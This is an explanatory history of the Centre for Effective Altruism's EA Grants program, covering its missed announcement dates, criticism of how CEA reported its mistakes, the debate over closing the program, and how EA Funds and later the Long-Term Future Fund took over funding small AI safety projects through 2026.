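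| September 2018 | Another round "early next year" | CEA never held it |

CEA later explained that it had realized soon after the February announcement how much work an open round would take. This makes the April and August announcements harder to understand, because CEA still had nobody to do that work. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, September 2018* (2018) shows that it was still recruiting someone to run the program when the round opened.

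Ross admitted that CEA had not corrected the last of these statements when it became clear there would be no round in early 2019. CEA edited its September announcement on 19 March 2019, but the text still includes the promise of a next round "early next year".

CEA also did not update the program's website when applications reopened in September 2018, so visitors that month still read that applications were closed.

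### Who relied on the announcements

In April 2018, Nick Beckstead worked at Open Philanthropy and was the only manager of two of the four EA Funds, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the fund for building the EA community. He wrote that month that he didn't have time to vet small new projects, and he encouraged people to apply to EA Grants, which he expected to "have more time to vet such projects".

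At that point EA Grants took applications only by referral. The public round was five months away, and Ross's arrival eight. Beckstead was better placed than almost anyone to know this, as a CEA trustee who had led Open Philanthropy's investigation of its grant to CEA. Since even he got it wrong, ordinary applicants had little chance of knowing whether they could apply.

For several months, then, someone with a small AI safety project and no connections could not get either program to consider it. By July 2018 the LTFF held more than $1 million but had made only one grant, of about $14,000. The next month Beckstead granted about $1.4 million from his two funds. EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018) lists five recipients, all existing organizations, including CEA, which received about $219,000.

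Some donors also reportedly took the lack of an EA Grant as a sign that a project was not worth funding, at a time when most projects could not apply. People planning new ways to fund small projects assumed that a multimillion-dollar program was about to open. CEA now accepts on its mistakes page that it gave the community a false impression about the need for other sources of funding.

### Did CEA understate its mistakes?

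The anonymous critic who reviewed CEA's programs in 2022 thought CEA had admitted too little, and the strongest evidence concerns the missed dates. On its mistakes page, CEA originally mentioned only the February 2018 announcement and said it had not given the public a new timeline afterward. The critic found at least four later updates, most too optimistic about the date or the money. CEA then rewrote the entry to admit that it had missed dates "several times during 2018".

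The EA Grants entry also still doesn't mention that CEA gave out far less money than it had announced, although CEA admits to the same failing in its entry on Community Building Grants. The critic also pointed out that Ross's post never explained why CEA ran two more rounds after the first. Either nobody had noticed the problems with records and payments, or CEA went ahead even though somebody had.

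The critic was probably the forum user who had questioned Ross about the budgets in 2019, since the critic claimed to have been the first to raise the shortfall in public. The two sets of complaints therefore shouldn't count as independent. But the charge about the dates can be checked against CEA's public announcements.

Max Dalton, who had announced EA Grants in 2017 and became CEA's head in January 2019, replied to the review. He said CEA had added many of the mistakes the critic had found to the page, but had deliberately left out others because the page was not meant to cover everything CEA had done inefficiently. That limit is sensible, but the shortfall still belongs on the page because applicants and donors had made plans around money that never came.

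Dalton also declined to publish CEA's internal evaluations of the grants. He wrote that the program "clearly had serious issues" and was too far from a well-run one for other grantmakers to learn much from it, and that preparing a public version would take staff time. His argument is more convincing about how CEA ran the program than about the grants themselves. It would still be useful to know whether a few thousand pounds helps someone enter AI safety research, even if the money came late.

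Dalton and the critic also disagreed about the remedy. CEA's policy is now to withhold dates and budgets until it is reasonably confident of meeting them. The critic objected that other people still have to plan around CEA, and that a wide range of dates, with a prompt correction when CEA falls behind, would help them more. Dalton answered that CEA announces most plans soon after making them and that anyone can ask about the rest. Asking works better, though, for people who already know someone at CEA.

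The critic nonetheless found that CEA had improved a good deal under the management in place since 2019, with more staff, fewer projects and fewer broken commitments. It still missed some dates. In July 2020 it said it expected to reopen applications for Community Building Grants around January 2021, but it did not announce the delay until March.

### The argument over closing

By November 2019 Ross thought the program was doing some good but doubted that it was different enough from EA Funds to justify keeping it. Many of the same people applied to both. She thought EA Grants could do three things that other funders in the movement had not done: decide very quickly when a project could not wait, find people outside Britain and the United States, and approach promising people before they applied. She was testing whether EA Funds could handle the urgent cases. CEA also had too many projects,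 and closing this one would free up staff.

Several readers worried about what would be lost. Milan Griffes argued for having several independent grantmakers in the same area, so that no one person's biases decide who gets money. Ross agreed in principle but thought running EA Grants took too much of CEA's focus and staff time.

Jan Kulveit applied this worry to work on existential risk, the area that includes AI safety. He feared that the LTFF would become too powerful a source of money for small projects, and he named Oliver Habryka, who had received the largest EA Grant of 2017 and by 2019 was one of the LTFF's managers. Kulveit expected applicants to start shaping their plans to fit the opinions Habryka published when explaining his choice of grants, though the choices themselves did not worry him.

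Ryan Carey suggested a compromise in which EA Grants would continue, perhaps under another name, as an option within EA Funds. He guessed that this would halve the overhead and preserve a separate grantmaker. Ross liked the idea, but CEA did not adopt it.

The forum user was more concerned about the amount of money. EA Funds also supported established organizations, so money moved there from EA Grants might never reach individuals. Individuals working on global poverty would have no fund to apply to, because the global poverty fund did not make grants to individuals. Ross could not say whether the program's anonymous donor would give to EA Funds instead.

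She noted that EA Funds had grown by $1.3 million from 2018 to 2019, while EA Grants had given out less than $1 million a year. She calculated that one more year of similar growth would cover the gap, provided that the number of good projects did not grow just as fast.

Ross's forecast of the money turned out to be cautious. Max Dalton and Jonas Vollmer (2020) reported in *Giving What We Can & EA Funds now operate independently of CEA* that donations to the four funds rose by 45% in 2020 to $6.5 million. The increase of about $2 million was more than twice what EA Grants is known to have given in its best year. EA Grants had already shrunk to about $200,000 by 2019, so closing it took away much less money than Ross had allowed for.

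It is harder to tell how much of the new money went to the kind of people EA Grants had supported. The LTFF gave 29% of its spring 2019 round to three organizations as general donations. If all the funds had divided their growth that way, Ross's $1.3 million would have left about $920,000 for individuals and small projects, barely enough to replace EA Grants at its former size. The actual growth of $2 million would have left $1.4 million.

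Her condition about good projects also seems to have held. The LTFF received a record 114 applications in one round, up from 91, but Dalton and Vollmer thought the number of strong ones was growing more slowly, if at all. They were judging their own program and could not count people who never applied.

### What replaced EA Grants

When EA Grants closed in April 2020, Ross told applicants to try EA Funds by mid-June. The global health fund was not taking open applications, so the forum user was right about that gap. CEA spent another $76,000 on the program in 2020, mostly to honor commitments from earlier years. Some of it went to small grants for organizations that were waiting for money from other donors.

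For people in AI safety, the replacement was already working. In the spring of 2019 the LTFF gave $875,150 to 21 recipients, slightly more than EA Grants had given in its whole referral round. At least eight were individuals working on AI safety or strategy, who received $239,000 between them. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) lists them:

- Alex Turner, a doctoral student, received $30,000 for a thesis on how to limit an AI system's side effects.
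- Orpheus Lummis received $10,000 to study machine learning and AI safety before a PhD.
- Tegan McCaslin, who had recently left AI Impacts, received $30,000 for independent research on AI forecasting and strategy.
- Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment.
- Shahar Avin received $40,000, partly to hire an assistant for research that uses role-play to explore AI strategy.
- Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo received $30,000 each for independent research on the basic concepts of AI safety.

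AI Safety Camp, whose organizers had applied to EA Grants the year before, received $25,000.

The LTFF also published its reasons for individual grants, which EA Grants had never done. Habryka wrote that he doubted Turner's line of research would help much with the central problems of AI safety, but he recommended the grant because he admired how Turner had gone about the work and because researchers he trusted were more hopeful. Readers could learn a lot from such explanations, but Kulveit worried that applicants would try to please grantmakers who published their opinions.

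CEA still had to approve each payment. It did not fund two further grants, worth $48,000 in total, that the managers had recommended. One did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. A private donor funded the other before CEA had decided on it, and the same donor or another one later funded the first.

CEA hired Jonas Vollmer to run EA Funds in July 2020. That December he began reporting directly to the board instead of to Dalton, although EA Funds and CEA remained part of the same legal entity, later called Effective Ventures. The split was meant to let each focus on fewer things.

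Less than five years later they reversed it. Effective Ventures was winding down, and EA Funds had only two full-time employees for a program that handled more than $10 million a year. In *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (2025), Caleb Parikh, Zachary Robinson and Oscar Howie argued that EA Funds would be more likely to survive inside CEA, with CEA's lawyers, accountants and operations staff. They acknowledged that the merger would put more decisions in one place and make CEA less focused, the two concerns that had conflicted in 2019.

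They also announced a two-month pause in processing new grants, gave the exact dates, and warned that applications sent after 9 May would wait until at least August. Applicants in 2018 had not received such useful information. EA Funds joined CEA that summer, and in March 2026 *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program* (Naomi N, 2026) announced that EA Funds would also take over evaluating Community Building Grants.

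Later in 2026 the LTFF's managers decided to close it. Since 2017 the fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, over twenty times as much as EA Grants. Parikh, who led the fund, explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that he and the other managers had work they considered more valuable, and that many other funders now supported AI safety. Some of the grants that excited him most, including grants to individuals, were also legally complicated and risky for CEA, and he had begun to consider only grants that CEA could easily handle.

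The old managers will direct up to three-quarters of the remaining money, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform that Habryka started. The rest, about $1 million, will go to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Parikh wanted a new name because he thought the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people. Kulveit had made much the same observation as a warning in 2019.

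EA Funds says anyone with an early project in AI safety or governance can apply to the new fund at any time. Grants will usually be under $150,000, and a first payment of $25,000 may determine whether a project gets started. This is close to what CEA set out to do in 2017, but the new fund has a full-time head and is hiring a second grantmaker. It has promised quarterly reports and declined to promise response times until it can "stand behind them". It has also agreed to an outside evaluation, which Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* schedules for early 2027.
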